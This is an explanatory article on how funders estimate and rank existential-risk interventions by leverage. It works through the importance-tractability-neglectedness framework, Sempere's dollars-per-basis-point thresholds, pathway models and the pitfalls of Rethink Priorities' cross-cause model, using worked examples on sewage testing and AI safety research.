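# Quantitative models for ranking existential risk interventions by leverage

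## What leverage means and what a ranking needs

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Possible causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control, and natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. Funders and researchers trying to make these catastrophes less likely have far less evidence about what works than someone buying malaria nets. No existential catastrophe has happened, nobody can run a trial on one, and nobody can count the catastrophes a project prevents.

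Leverage is the reduction in total existential risk that one more unit of money or effort produces. Suppose a funder has $1 million and two applications. One group wants to set up sites that test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, so that health authorities notice a new pandemic weeks earlier. The other wants to hire researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The funder wants to know which grant would reduce total risk more.

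### Units and baselines

The numbers for these two projects are all invented. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is 1% from pandemics and 10% from AI. Reductions in such risks are usually small, so they are customarily measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A project that lowers the pandemic risk from 1% to 0.99% removes one basis point.

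That is an absolute reduction, the number of points taken off the risk. A relative reduction is the fraction of the risk that is removed, and the two are easy to confuse in a grant proposal. Cutting the risk by 10% means a reduction of 10 basis points for pandemics but 100 for AI, so comparisons between different risks only work in absolute terms.

The reduction also has to be counterfactual, meaning the difference between the risk with the project and the risk without it. If the testing sites take 0.2 basis points off the pandemic risk, but a health ministry would have built a quarter of them anyway, only 0.15 counts as the grant's effect. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research, pointed out that without a given grant the work generally still gets done, only later. In his model, each extra dollar brings the solution forward by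 1/R years, where R is what the field spends in a year. In a field that spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by a little under four days. The funder can add some credit for the million that somebody else no longer has to spend at the end, though Cotton-Barratt thought this would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. He also assumed that other funders do not react to the grant, but a grant can attract money to a field or drive it away.

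Finally, leverage is the marginal effect of the next dollar, not the average effect of all the dollars spent so far. The marginal effect falls below the average because people take the best opportunities first. For a problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt argued, the expected benefit should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling adds about the same benefit. Suppose each doubling of a field's total spending removes 10 basis points of risk. Growth from $1 million to $128 million is seven doublings and removes 70 basis points, an average of 0.55 per million dollars. The next million removes only 0.11, so a funder who relied on the average would overestimate its effect by a factor of about five.

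"High priority" can mean that the world should spend a lot on an area in total, or that extra spending on it would be especially valuable now. Leverage refers to the second meaning. Cotton-Barratt drew this distinction in a 2016 talk that compares doing good to mining for gold. Climate change might rank very high in the first sense but only modestly in the second, because so much money already goes to it.

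### The chain

For a single project, leverage breaks down into a product of three rates:

leverage = (change in total risk per change in one component risk) × (change in that component per unit of project output) × (output per dollar)

The component is one of the risks that make up the total, here pandemics or AI. Output is whatever the project produces and can count. The invented figures for the two applications look like this:

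| | Sewage testing | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Output per $1 million | 4 sites | 5 researcher-years |
| Component risk removed per unit of output | 0.05 basis points | 0.03 basis points |
| Total risk removed per basis point of component risk | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Leverage per $1 million | 0.18 basis points | 0.15 basis points |

The factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are below 1 because a world that escapes one catastrophe can still suffer another. If AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe regardless, only 90% of the futures saved from a pandemic will also survive AI.

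Sewage testing ranks ahead of AI research, but its lead is unreliable. A budget shows how many sites $1 million buys, but how much one site lowers the chance of extinction is a guess that no existing data set can settle. If a researcher-year removes 0.04 basis points instead of 0.03, AI research leads by 0.20 to 0.18. If the ministry would have built one of the four sites anyway, sewage testing drops to 0.135 and again falls behind. Because the factors are multiplied, a percentage error in any one of them causes the same percentage error in the result, and a zero in any one makes the result zero.

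Cotton-Barratt used a similar product in his talk. He treated the value of a piece of work as roughly the effectiveness of the area, multiplied by how effective the intervention is relative to others in the area and how effective the team is relative to other teams. He concluded that a funder who likes the area and the intervention but can find only a mediocre team may do better to look for another team, or to improve this one, than to fund the work as it stands.

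The chain is a simple directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Here each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the points are dollars, sites, pandemic risk and total risk, in that order. Real projects tend to have more than one path. For example, AI safety researchers may publish a method that makes AI systems more reliable but also more profitable, which speeds up their development. For small changes, the rule is to multiply the effects along each path and add the results, with a minus sign for harm.

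"Leverage" has a somewhat different meaning in systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. Donella Meadows, in *Leverage Points*, used the term for places in a system, such as a company or an ecosystem, where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". Her definition leaves out what it costs to produce the shift. An international treaty on virus research might be a leverage point in her sense and still have poor leverage per dollar, if a billion dollars of lobbying did little to advance it. A project with a weak effect can have high leverage per dollar if it is cheap enough.

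### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Most readers who have met this kind of calculation will have met it as a framework for choosing between whole problems. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is the careers organisation's quantified version. It has three factors:

- importance, or scale: the good done per percentage of the problem solved
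- tractability, or solvability: the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar or person represents

Multiply them and the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt wrote the same thing with derivatives. If V is value, s the share of the problem solved and r the resources already at work, then

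dV/dr = (dV/ds) × (r × ds/dr) × (1/r)

He conceded that the algebra is trivial, since it only adds terms that cancel out. He split the product up because people may find the pieces easier to estimate than the whole. If "good" means basis points of reduction in total existential risk, the product is the leverage of a typical extra dollar in the area.

The scoring rubric of 80,000 Hours can be used to calculate leverage. Suppose solving a problem would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, and 1,000 people work on it at a cost of $100 million a year. One more person would then reduce the risk by 1% × 10% ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001 percentage points, which is a hundredth of a basis point. One more million dollars would reduce it by a tenth of a basis point. The rubric uses logarithmic scores, in which two points represent a factor of ten,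 so the scores are added rather than multiplied. Here, 14 for scale, 6 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness total 26, which converts back to the same 0.0001 percentage points per person.

If returns are logarithmic, using a doubling understates the effect of marginal money. The first extra 1% of funding achieves more than a hundredth of what a doubling does, so the marginal figure is about 0.14 basis points per million rather than 0.1. This difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

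An area's score covers a wide range of projects. In data Cotton-Barratt showed on health interventions in poor countries, the best group was about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Nobody has data of that quality for existential risk, but if the spread is even a hundredth as wide, choosing the right project within an area could matter as much as choosing the area.

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, but it may vary less than one would expect. In his essay on research, Cotton-Barratt derived a marginal benefit of kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the investment so far, and k is about p/ln(y/z), with p the probability of success by the time total investment reaches y. Because k depends on the logarithm of y/z, a bad guess about difficulty has a limited effect on the estimate. Someone who expects even odds of success after a hundredfold increase in investment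 gets k = 0.11, and someone who thinks it will take a thousandfold increase gets 0.07. The result does not hold for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or certain to stay out of reach for a long time, like sending people to other stars. It also applies to problems that can be solved once and for all, whereas plenty of work on existential risk, such as keeping a monitoring network running, is ongoing.

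The most common way to get a wrong answer from the framework is to change the problem partway through. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) describes estimates that combine the importance of a broad problem with the funding of a narrow one. If an advocate of sewage testing counted the whole pandemic risk as the problem, but counted only the $1 million a year spent on sewage testing instead of the $100 million spent on pandemic prevention, the product would be 100 times too high. 80,000 Hours gives the same warning and adds that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones even when the problem is defined consistently, so an analyst who wants a higher score can get one by defining the problem more narrowly.

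*Against neglectedness* makes the more basic objection that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Neglectedness is a proxy for diminishing returns, and it misleads where returns do not diminish or where others have stayed away for good reason. This seems right for projects. If a funder can estimate directly what the next million will do, the amount already spent is one input to that estimate and needs no separate score. The three factors are most useful when nobody can estimate the links in the chain.

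### Why a ranking asks for less than a price

The figure of 0.05 basis points per site should be a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Suppose each project's true effect follows a lognormal distribution, with a 90% chance of falling between one-fifth of the estimate and five times the estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing new random values from the distributions each time, and records the results. If the two errors are independent, sewage testing beats AI research in about 55% of runs, so the ranking is close to a coin toss.

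The two estimates could also share nearly all of the fivefold uncertainty. This could happen if the same analyst made both and overestimated what the projects achieve by the same unknown factor, while the errors specific to each project stayed within a factor of 1.2. Sewage testing now wins in about 89% of runs, even though each price is as uncertain as before. The shared factor multiplies both prices, so it cancels when they are compared, and only errors that differ between the options can affect the ranking.

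An uncertain input matters less to a ranking when the options share it. Two AI safety projects, each estimated as a relative cut in AI risk, both depend on how large that risk is, so a funder can rank them without knowing its size. When comparing an AI project with a pandemic project, the sizes of the two risks no longer cancel, and people disagree enormously about them. Rankings within one risk should therefore be much more reliable than rankings across risks. This is a problem because choices across risks often involve the most money.

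80,000 Hours views its own scores in much the same way, and prefers relative comparisons to absolute estimates. It has reasonable confidence in an ordering only when two problems differ by at least four points, which is a factor of a hundred, and it calls a difference of three or fewer a close call. By that standard, the gap between 0.18 and 0.15 basis points is far too small to support a ranking. The organisation also does not believe the 10,000-fold differences that its scores sometimes produce, partly because a very high score may be a mistake that nobody has noticed. The same worry applies to the top project on any list, because a project is more likely to rank first if errors have inflated its score.

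The funder also cannot decide from a ranking alone whether to spend the $1 million, because the better of two applications may still be a poor use of money. To decide, the funder needs the actual cost per basis point and a threshold to compare it with.

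## Pricing a reduction in risk in dollars per basis point

The price of a reduction in risk is the inverse of leverage: the dollars needed to remove one basis point. The invented sewage-testing project removes 0.18 basis points of total risk per $1 million, so it costs $5.6 million per basis point. The AI safety project removes 0.15, so it costs $6.7 million. Funders like this unit because it puts projects against very different risks on one scale and lets them compare the price with a budget or a cut-off. If the estimates are right, a funder who spends $100 million and never pays more than $10 million per basis point should remove at least ten basis points.

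Two prices are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of basis point. Estimates differ in whether they cover a century or a single year, whether they count only extinction, and whether they quote an annual cost or a total. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (AI Impacts, 2016) puts the price of cutting the probability of extinction between 2015 and 2100 by 0.01% at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion per year, so the total is roughly 85 times higher before discounting. Its figure for asteroid defence, $58 billion a year, was scaled up from a $250 million programme. No amount of spending on asteroid defence could buy a full basis point, because on AI Impacts' own numbers the entire extinction risk from asteroids over the period is less than a hundredth of a basis point.

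### Three questions that get the same unit

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) argues that people pricing existential risk have confused three questions: how much a saved world is worth, how cheap an existential risk project must be to beat spending on global health, and how cheaply the best available project can reduce the risk. Sempere wrote the piece for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it.

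To value averting an existential catastrophe, economists usually start from what people will pay for their own safety. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies apply to safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. At the same rate, a reduction of one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion across the US population.

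That number can justify a very large total budget, but only when combined with an estimate of what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk over the next decade, even with no weight on future generations. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses risk estimates from a forecasting tournament and values a 1% relative cut in extinction risk up to 2050 at $34.5 billion to the US government. Converting that value to a price per basis point requires an estimate of the total risk.

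The dollar value of a basis point doesn't help a funder choose between existential risk projects, because it is the same whichever project removes the risk. If one project's basis point is worth $340 billion, so is every other project's. Counting future generations can make that value astronomically larger, but it doesn't change the ranking. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, uses an estimate of 1.4 × 10^52 expected future lives, but disputes that preventing extinction in the next few decades does much to secure them.

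The comparison with global health replaces the value of a life with the lowest known price of saving one, about $5,000. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are orders of magnitude) pointed out that this is 2,000 times lower than Jones's $10 million. With 7 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk is 700,000 expected deaths, which at $5,000 each comes to $3.5 billion. The user Khorton gave this answer when someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars to trade for a basis point. Sempere's own answer at the time was upwards of $70 billion, because he also counted future people, discounted at 5% a year, which multiplies the figure by 20.

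Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mentioned in an interview that the organization had a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Sempere reads this as a threshold for beating global development work. It would make no sense as the price a funder with a limited budget should accept, because $20 billion is more than Sempere thought the whole field had to spend.

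The answer also depends on whose interests count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only people who exist anyway and estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per year of life saved. That is less cost-effective than the best global health projects but more so than marginal healthcare spending in rich countries.

To rank existential risk projects, a funder needs to know the price of the best available alternative. Sempere compares this to buying headphones: a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a project at $3 billion per basis point might be a better use of money than malaria nets and still be a terrible purchase if another project offers the same reduction for $30 million.

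Few of the published prices address this question. The best known comes from Linch, another forum user, who set the bar at $100 million to $1 billion per basis point based on a gut feeling about the pool of grants. He later called the figures off-the-cuff and worried that others would build too much on them. Some already had. Thomas Kwa, who estimated prices for a wide range of effective altruist work, worked backwards from Linch's number, so the two are not independent evidence. The median of the bars that Grilo collected is equivalent to about $460 million, but these are personal guesses, and their median is hard to interpret if the people guessing had different questions in mind. The think tank Rethink Priorities has a cost-effectiveness model whose default project removes 0.6% of risk for $8–20 billion. If that means percentage points, the price is $133–333 million per basis point, not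 the $1.6–4 million in Sempere's list. In either case, the project is only an illustration.

### Three thresholds

Sempere thinks that direct estimates of how much risk a project removes may not convince even the person who makes them. A threshold is easier to use because the funder only has to judge whether a project falls above or below it, and many projects will be far enough from the threshold for a crude estimate to settle that.

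Sempere calls his most demanding threshold the minimum willingness to pay. He divided the money available for reducing existential risk, $3–15 billion, by the total risk, which he put at 7–30% over roughly the next century. The midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) are $6.7 billion and 1,450 basis points, which gives $4.6 million per basis point. His simulation gave a mean of $5.4 million, a median of $4.2 million and a range of $1.5–13.2 million. He reasoned that spending all the community's money to bring the risk to zero would be a good outcome, so the community should be eager to fund risk reduction at that price.

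A tighter argument leads to the same number. Suppose funders spend the whole $6.7 billion, cheapest projects first. They cannot remove more risk than exists, so they pay at least $4.6 million per basis point on average, and the last project they fund costs at least as much as the average. Any project cheaper than $4.6 million per basis point should therefore be funded. This supports funding a project enthusiastically but never rejecting one, since the last project worth funding could cost far more. The argument fails if funders could eliminate all the risk and still have money left.

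To set a cost above which to reject projects, Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could mount against a threat like AI or a pandemic: 10–100 million people, paid $20,000–200,000 a year for 5–50 years, who bring the risk down from 100% to zero. The geometric midpoints multiply to about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. His simulation gives the same median, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. If a project costs more than this per basis point, even humanity's largest effort could not eliminate the risk at that rate. He takes such a cost as a sign of gross inefficiency, or of a "Pascal's mugging", where someone asks for money by citing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

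Sempere concedes that the amount humanity could spend does not logically limit what a small group of donors should pay, especially if they care more about the distant future. Like him, I would use that amount only as a filter in the early stages of research.

A funder who wants to discard only the hopeless cases should use the top of the range, $23 billion.

Between these two lines, the useful comparison is with something a funder could buy instead. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, compares its candidates with cash transfers. Sempere first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that focuses on AI, but its returns diminish steeply, its value varies from year to year, and it spends only about an hour on each grant, so he settled on technical AI safety research of the kind done at MATS, a programme that gives talented newcomers research mentors.

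He estimated its price from the top down, because the effect of a whole community is easier to picture than the tiny effect of one researcher. His inputs were:

- 300 to 10,000 people in the field
- $70,000–150,000 per person per year
- an average career of 3–7 years so far
- a total reduction in existential risk of 0.01% to 2%

Using the midpoints of the first three ranges, the field has cost about $800 million. If it has removed 30 basis points of risk, each basis point cost about $27 million, close to the median of $26.7 million in Sempere's simulation. The simulation's range is huge, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, and includes all of Linch's range. Sempere would fund a project that beats the benchmark, subject to the donor's preferences. If the project falls short, the donor can fund safety research instead.

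The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Sempere had no measurement of it and chose 2% as an upper bound because he was sure the true figure was below 5%. SoGive noted that it suspected a larger reduction, a smaller field and shorter careers, which would all lower the research's cost per basis point, and a higher cost per person, which would raise it. The benchmark is also an average over everything the field has done, whereas a funder pays for an additional researcher. Sempere argues that MATS probably does at least as well as the average because it selects unusually good people, which may be true but is also a judgement without data.

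Two inputs are out of date. The $3–15 billion in funds assumes that Open Philanthropy has around $10 billion, and the headcount starts from an 80,000 Hours estimate of 100 to 800 full-time equivalents in 2022, which Sempere extended upwards because interest had grown since. The ambitious threshold rises in proportion to the funds, so if $6–30 billion were available against the same risk, the mean would be $10.8 million. A higher estimate of the risk would lower the mean.

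Doubling the headcount in the formula doubles the price per basis point, but a field twice the size has presumably removed more risk as well, so both inputs need to change together. If returns are logarithmic, though, each doubling of the total effort halves what one more researcher adds. Sempere points out that the benchmark would have to be updated or dropped if a new billionaire funded all the plausible safety research.

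### Average the effect, not the cost

Sempere reported his results both as dollars per basis point and as basis points per $1 million. The last column below converts his mean effect to dollars per basis point.

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Mean cost per basis point | Mean effect per $1 million | Price implied by mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All funds against all risk | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | 0.288 basis points | $3.5 million |
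| AI safety research | $26.7 million | $94 billion | 0.136 basis points | $7.4 million |
| Largest possible effort | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | 0.00066 basis points | $1.5 billion |

The same model gives AI safety research a mean cost per basis point nearly 13,000 times the cost implied by its mean effect. Judged by the mean cost, safety research fails even the threshold for the largest possible effort, but it is nearly good enough to fund enthusiastically if judged by the cost implied by the mean effect.

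Suppose $1 million spent on a project removes either 0.2 basis points or 0.0002, with equal probability. The cost per basis point is then either $5 million or $5 billion, so the mean cost is about $2.5 billion. But a funder who puts $1 million into each of 100 independent projects like this should expect to remove about 10 basis points for $100 million, or about $10 million per basis point. Dividing $1 million by the mean effect, 0.1001 basis points, gives the same answer. The mean cost is so much higher because it assumes the funder keeps paying until a full basis point is removed, even when the project barely works.

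Funders do not make that promise. They spend a fixed budget, and the reduction they should expect is

expected reduction = budget × mean effect per dollar

so the effect per dollar is the quantity to average. Sempere notes in passing that the mean of an inverse is not in general the inverse of the mean. In his benchmark the problem is extreme. He recommends beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities. Fitting one to his range of 0.01% to 2%, with lognormal distributions for the other inputs, reproduces his mean effect of 0.136 almost exactly. That beta distribution has so much of its probability close to zero that the true mean of the cost is infinite. The $94 billion is an accident of the random draws in one simulation, and another run could give a very different number.

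Averaging costs per basis point is even more misleading when a project can do harm. If $1 million has an even chance of removing 0.2 basis points of risk or adding 0.1, the mean reduction is 0.05 basis points, which gives a cost of $20 million per basis point. The costs per basis point in the two cases are $5 million and minus $10 million, which average to minus $2.5 million, so the risk of harm makes the project appear to save money. This matters for the benchmark because Sempere is not sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm, since it may have alerted less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could become. He modelled only the positive effect, so if the harm is real, 0.136 overestimates the net effect.

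The median avoids the arithmetic trap, since the median cost is the inverse of the median effect. But it leaves out how much larger the effect is in the best cases, which here account for most of the expected benefit. The benchmark's median cost is $26.7 million, so the sewage-testing and AI safety applications, at $5.6 million and $6.7 million, look four or five times better. But their figures of 0.18 and 0.15 basis points are expected effects, and the benchmark's expected effect is 0.136. On that comparison, sewage testing is ahead by about a third and the AI safety project by a tenth, which is well within the error of either estimate.

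## Estimating one intervention step by step

The case for sewage testing depends on one figure, the 0.05 basis points of pandemic risk that each site removes, which nobody can judge by intuition. A pathway model breaks this figure into smaller parts. The analyst lists the steps from the spending to a lower risk, gives each step a probability or a size, multiplies them, and subtracts any reduction that would have happened without the money. People may at least have evidence about a single step, such as how often health officials act on an early warning.

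This table shows one way to break down the figure for the four sites that $1 million buys. All the inputs are invented. The last column gives the uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 3 means a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the median and three times the median.

| Step | Mean estimate | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from pandemics this century | 100 basis points | 2 |
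| Share of that risk from pathogens that sewage tests could catch in time | 40% | 1.3 |
| Chance that the four sites are the first to detect such a pathogen | 5% | 3 |
| Chance that health authorities act on the warning | 50% | 1.3 |
| Cut in the chance of an existential catastrophe if they act | 20% | 2.5 |

The product is 0.2 basis points, or 0.05 for each of the four sites. If the health ministry would have built one of them anyway, the estimate falls to 0.15 basis points.

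Each probability has to be conditional on the steps above it. The fourth row is how often authorities would heed a warning from a handful of sites about a virus nobody has seen before, not how often they heed warnings in general.

If the rows are independent and lognormal, 90% of Monte Carlo runs fall between 0.024 and 0.63 basis points. The mean is still 0.2, but the median is 0.12, and about 69% of runs are below the mean.

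The chance of detection contributes most to the uncertainty in the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent factors add up, and detection accounts for 45% of the total, the effect of acting for 32%, the size of the pandemic risk for 18%, and the other two rows together for 5%. If a study established exactly how likely the authorities are to act, the uncertainty factor for the whole estimate would only shrink from 5.1 to 5.0. Narrowing the factor for detection from 3 to 1.5 would reduce the overall factor from 5.1 to 3.6.

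### How many steps to list

The more steps an analyst lists, the lower the estimated chance of success tends to be. In 2026, an advocacy group seeking an international ban on superintelligent AI estimated that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of success. One of the people behind the estimate had listed the main barriers, given each a probability conditional on clearing the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities. But people can make the result as small as they like by adding barriers, so this person went back to a gut feeling, which the exercise had lowered a little. Two of the group's staff guessed separately, and both put the chance near 10%, rising to 30% for $500 million a year.

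The group changed its title after readers complained that it stated a gut feeling. The worry about long chains is still fair, because a chain covers only one route to success, and a project that fails at one step may succeed another way. The remedy is to model the other routes too and add up their contributions without counting the same success twice.

The guesses also leave out how much risk a ban would remove and how long it would hold. A funder needs both to convert a 10% chance of a ban into basis points of risk reduction. One critic argued that warning governments about powerful AI could start an arms race, which would make the effect negative. Returns also diminish quickly under the group's own estimates. The first $50 million a year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a ban and the next $450 million adds 20, so each dollar beyond the first $50 million adds, on average, less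 than a quarter as much.

### Software for uncertain inputs

Guesstimate is a web-based spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers, and it reruns the simulation whenever the user changes a cell. Squiggle, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is a small programming language for the same purpose. In Squiggle, "8 to 20" stands for a distribution with 90% of its probability between those two numbers. Squigglepy, by Peter Wildeford, is a Python package with similar functions.

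These tools save labour, but they help with ranking mainly because they handle shared inputs consistently. If two pandemic projects use the same variable for pandemic risk, each run uses one draw for both, so the shared error cancels when they are compared. Someone who fills a spreadsheet with separate best and worst cases loses this cancellation, and may compare one project's worst case with another's best.

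The software can't detect which other inputs should be correlated. A government that reads sewage data quickly is probably also more likely to act on it, but the software will draw the two inputs independently unless the analyst links them. It also accepts any range the analyst enters, including one with no evidence behind it.

### The cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model is one of the most elaborate public models of this kind. It compares existential risk projects with global health and animal welfare projects, so its results are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

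For an existential risk project, the user specifies the cost, the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the proportion by which it changes the yearly risk. The user also sets the yearly risk of extinction in each future era and how far ahead to count. By default, the count stops in the year 3023, and the Earth's carrying capacity limits the population. Projects change the risk for only a few decades.

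The program makes 150,000 runs. In each run, it draws a value for every input and then randomly determines how certain critical events turn out. Rethink Priorities simulates these events so that users can see how often the money achieves nothing. Taking 30% off the value of a project with a 30% chance of failing would be simpler and give the same average, but it wouldn't show this. In most runs, the project changes nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few, the project prevents an extinction, and in others it causes one.

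The default settings for a large project to prevent AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, are:

- a cost of $8–20 billion
- a 97.3% chance of no effect
- a 70% chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- harm 30% as large as the benefit would have been, if the effect is bad

A project on nearly the scale of the Manhattan Project changed nothing in over 99.6% of the simulated runs. This share is higher than 97.3% because a project that changes the risk still matters only in runs where the change decides whether a catastrophe happens. One user had assumed that such a project would make a difference in more than 10% of possible worlds.

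Another user thought $8 billion should buy better odds. The developers answered that the technical problem may be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or so easy that others will solve it without the project. Even if it is neither, someone still has to get the solution adopted. They conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, so it might be more realistic to assume a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

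The 0.6% reduction that people quote for this project comes from a discussion of these defaults in which a commenter used a 3% chance of success. Working backwards, a success would have to remove 20%, either 20 percentage points or a fifth of the risk. But 3% is a rounded figure for the chance of any effect, good or bad, and the sum left out the harm. Including both corrections gives

2.7% × (70% − 30% × 30%) × 20% = 0.33%

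which is little more than half the quoted figure. If that means percentage points, a basis point costs about $240–610 million. If it means a fraction of an AI risk of 10%, the reduction is only 3.3 basis points, and each costs $2.4–6.1 billion. The ambiguity between absolute and relative reductions therefore matters more than the backfire term that the sum omitted.

None of these prices deserves much weight. Rethink Priorities meant its defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its team could not agree on the values, and it told users to put very little trust in them. Its default for a small AI project is a reduction of 0.01 to 0.55 basis points, which one reader thought far too low. Another commenter warned that many users would adopt the defaults anyway, and the circulation of the 0.6% figure supports that warning.

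### Results that depend on rare runs

The ranking by DALYs differs from a ranking by leverage. With the default settings, a project against natural disasters scores within the same order of magnitude as the two AI projects, although the risk of extinction from natural disasters is tiny. Rethink Priorities explained that most of the value over the next thousand years comes from preventing smaller disasters that kill many people without ending humanity. The model also omits futures where people survive but the outcome is as bad as extinction, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The usual definition of existential catastrophe includes these futures.

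If the user extends the horizon so that people can settle other star systems, two inputs take over: how fast humanity expands and how long it lasts. The model assumes expansion at a constant speed v in every direction, so after t years the settled volume is proportional to v³t³. If humanity lasts T years, the total number of life-years is proportional to

v³ × T⁴

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the value of survival by 8, and doubling the duration multiplies it by 16, while doubling the number of people per star only doubles it. This explains why Rethink Priorities found that the value of individual lives made so little difference. A funder comparing projects in basis points can leave these factors out.

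The simulation also handles long horizons poorly. One user set the expansion speed to 90% of the speed of light and the length of the future to 100 million years, yet the estimate for a small project against biological risks never exceeded about 1,000 DALYs averted per $1,000. Rethink Priorities suspected that the 150,000 runs included some prevented catastrophes but no prevented extinctions. When it raised the probability of extinction, the estimates became very large.

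If a project prevents extinction in one out of a million runs, a batch of 150,000 runs has a 14% chance of containing at least one such case. In the other 86% of batches, the estimated benefit is zero, and a batch with a single case overstates the benefit almost sevenfold. For AI, where the project can also cause extinction, Rethink Priorities found that the average switched between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of runs.

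Simulation is a poor way to estimate an average that depends on such rare cases. When the steps are independent, the analyst can multiply their means and use simulation only to estimate the spread. The developers preferred simulation because it works for almost any structure, while direct formulas can fail as a model grows. Michael Dickens, who worked on the model, later wrote code for direct calculation but had not tried to run the whole model on it.

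### Projects that backfire

The sum for the AI megaproject can be written in a general form. If a project has a probability e of any effect, a probability p that the effect is good, a reduction G when it is good, and harm of h × G when it is bad, then

expected reduction = e × G × [p − (1 − p) × h]

The project helps on average only if p, the chance of a good effect, is greater than h/(1 + h), where h is the size of the harm relative to the benefit. If the harm would be 30% as large as the benefit, the break-even chance is 23%, well below the default of 70%. If harm and benefit are equally large, the break-even chance is 50%, and a project with a 55% chance of doing good has a tenth of the expected risk reduction it would have if it could not backfire.

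A companion analysis in the same series modeled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects. Five of them show how much each input matters. The reductions are in basis points per $1 billion.

| Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Harm relative to benefit | Reduction if good | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.1–1.0 | 0.5–5 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 0.8 |
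| 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 50–150 | 72 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 567 |

Raising the chance of a good effect from 55% to 90% doubles the expected reduction, while raising the size of a success from 0.5–5 to 500–1,000 basis points multiplies it by about 350. The analyst considered the last two projects implausible, so the real range is narrower. The size of a success is still the first input to debate, and it has the least evidence behind it.

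Whether an intervention helps or harms matters more to a funder who dislikes risking harm. Under nearly all the risk-averse weightings in the cross-cause model, the default AI megaproject has a negative score, even though its plain average is positive.

Rethink Priorities worries more about a link between the chance of backfire and the value of the future. Suppose survival is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100 units, and a project that backfires raises extinction risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. If the chance of backfire is 30% in both cases, the average benefit is (0.7 − 0.3) × 50.5, or about 20 units per unit of risk changed. If the chance is instead 5% when survival is worth 1 and 55% when it is worth 100, the overall chance of backfire is still 30%, but the average falls to minus 4.6. A model that draws the two inputs independently cannot capture this effect. Nobody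 has shown that such a link exists, so it is a reason for caution about the result rather than evidence that AI projects do harm.

### Reforming the White House for $100 million or $10 billion

A short chain can be wrong by a factor of a hundred even when nobody disputes the probabilities. One model estimated the benefits of improving powerful institutions, including the Executive Office of the President of the United States. A reader tried to use the published model to work out the cost of reducing existential risk from the Office. As he understood it, spending $10 billion over a century would halve that risk, but 40% of the improvement would have happened anyway. That gave a net reduction of 0.135 percentage points, or 1.35 basis points per $1 billion.

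Those figures imply that the Office accounts for 45 basis points of existential risk:

45 × 50% × (100% − 40%) = 13.5 basis points

One of the people behind the model replied that the calculation used the wrong spending figure. The estimate was for a single commitment of $100 million, perhaps spread over several years, with effects lasting a century. The same 13.5 basis points are then equivalent to 135 per $1 billion, and the cost per basis point falls from about $740 million to $7.4 million. No other input affects the result nearly as much. For example, if 80% of the improvement would have happened anyway, instead of 40%, the estimate falls only by a factor of three.

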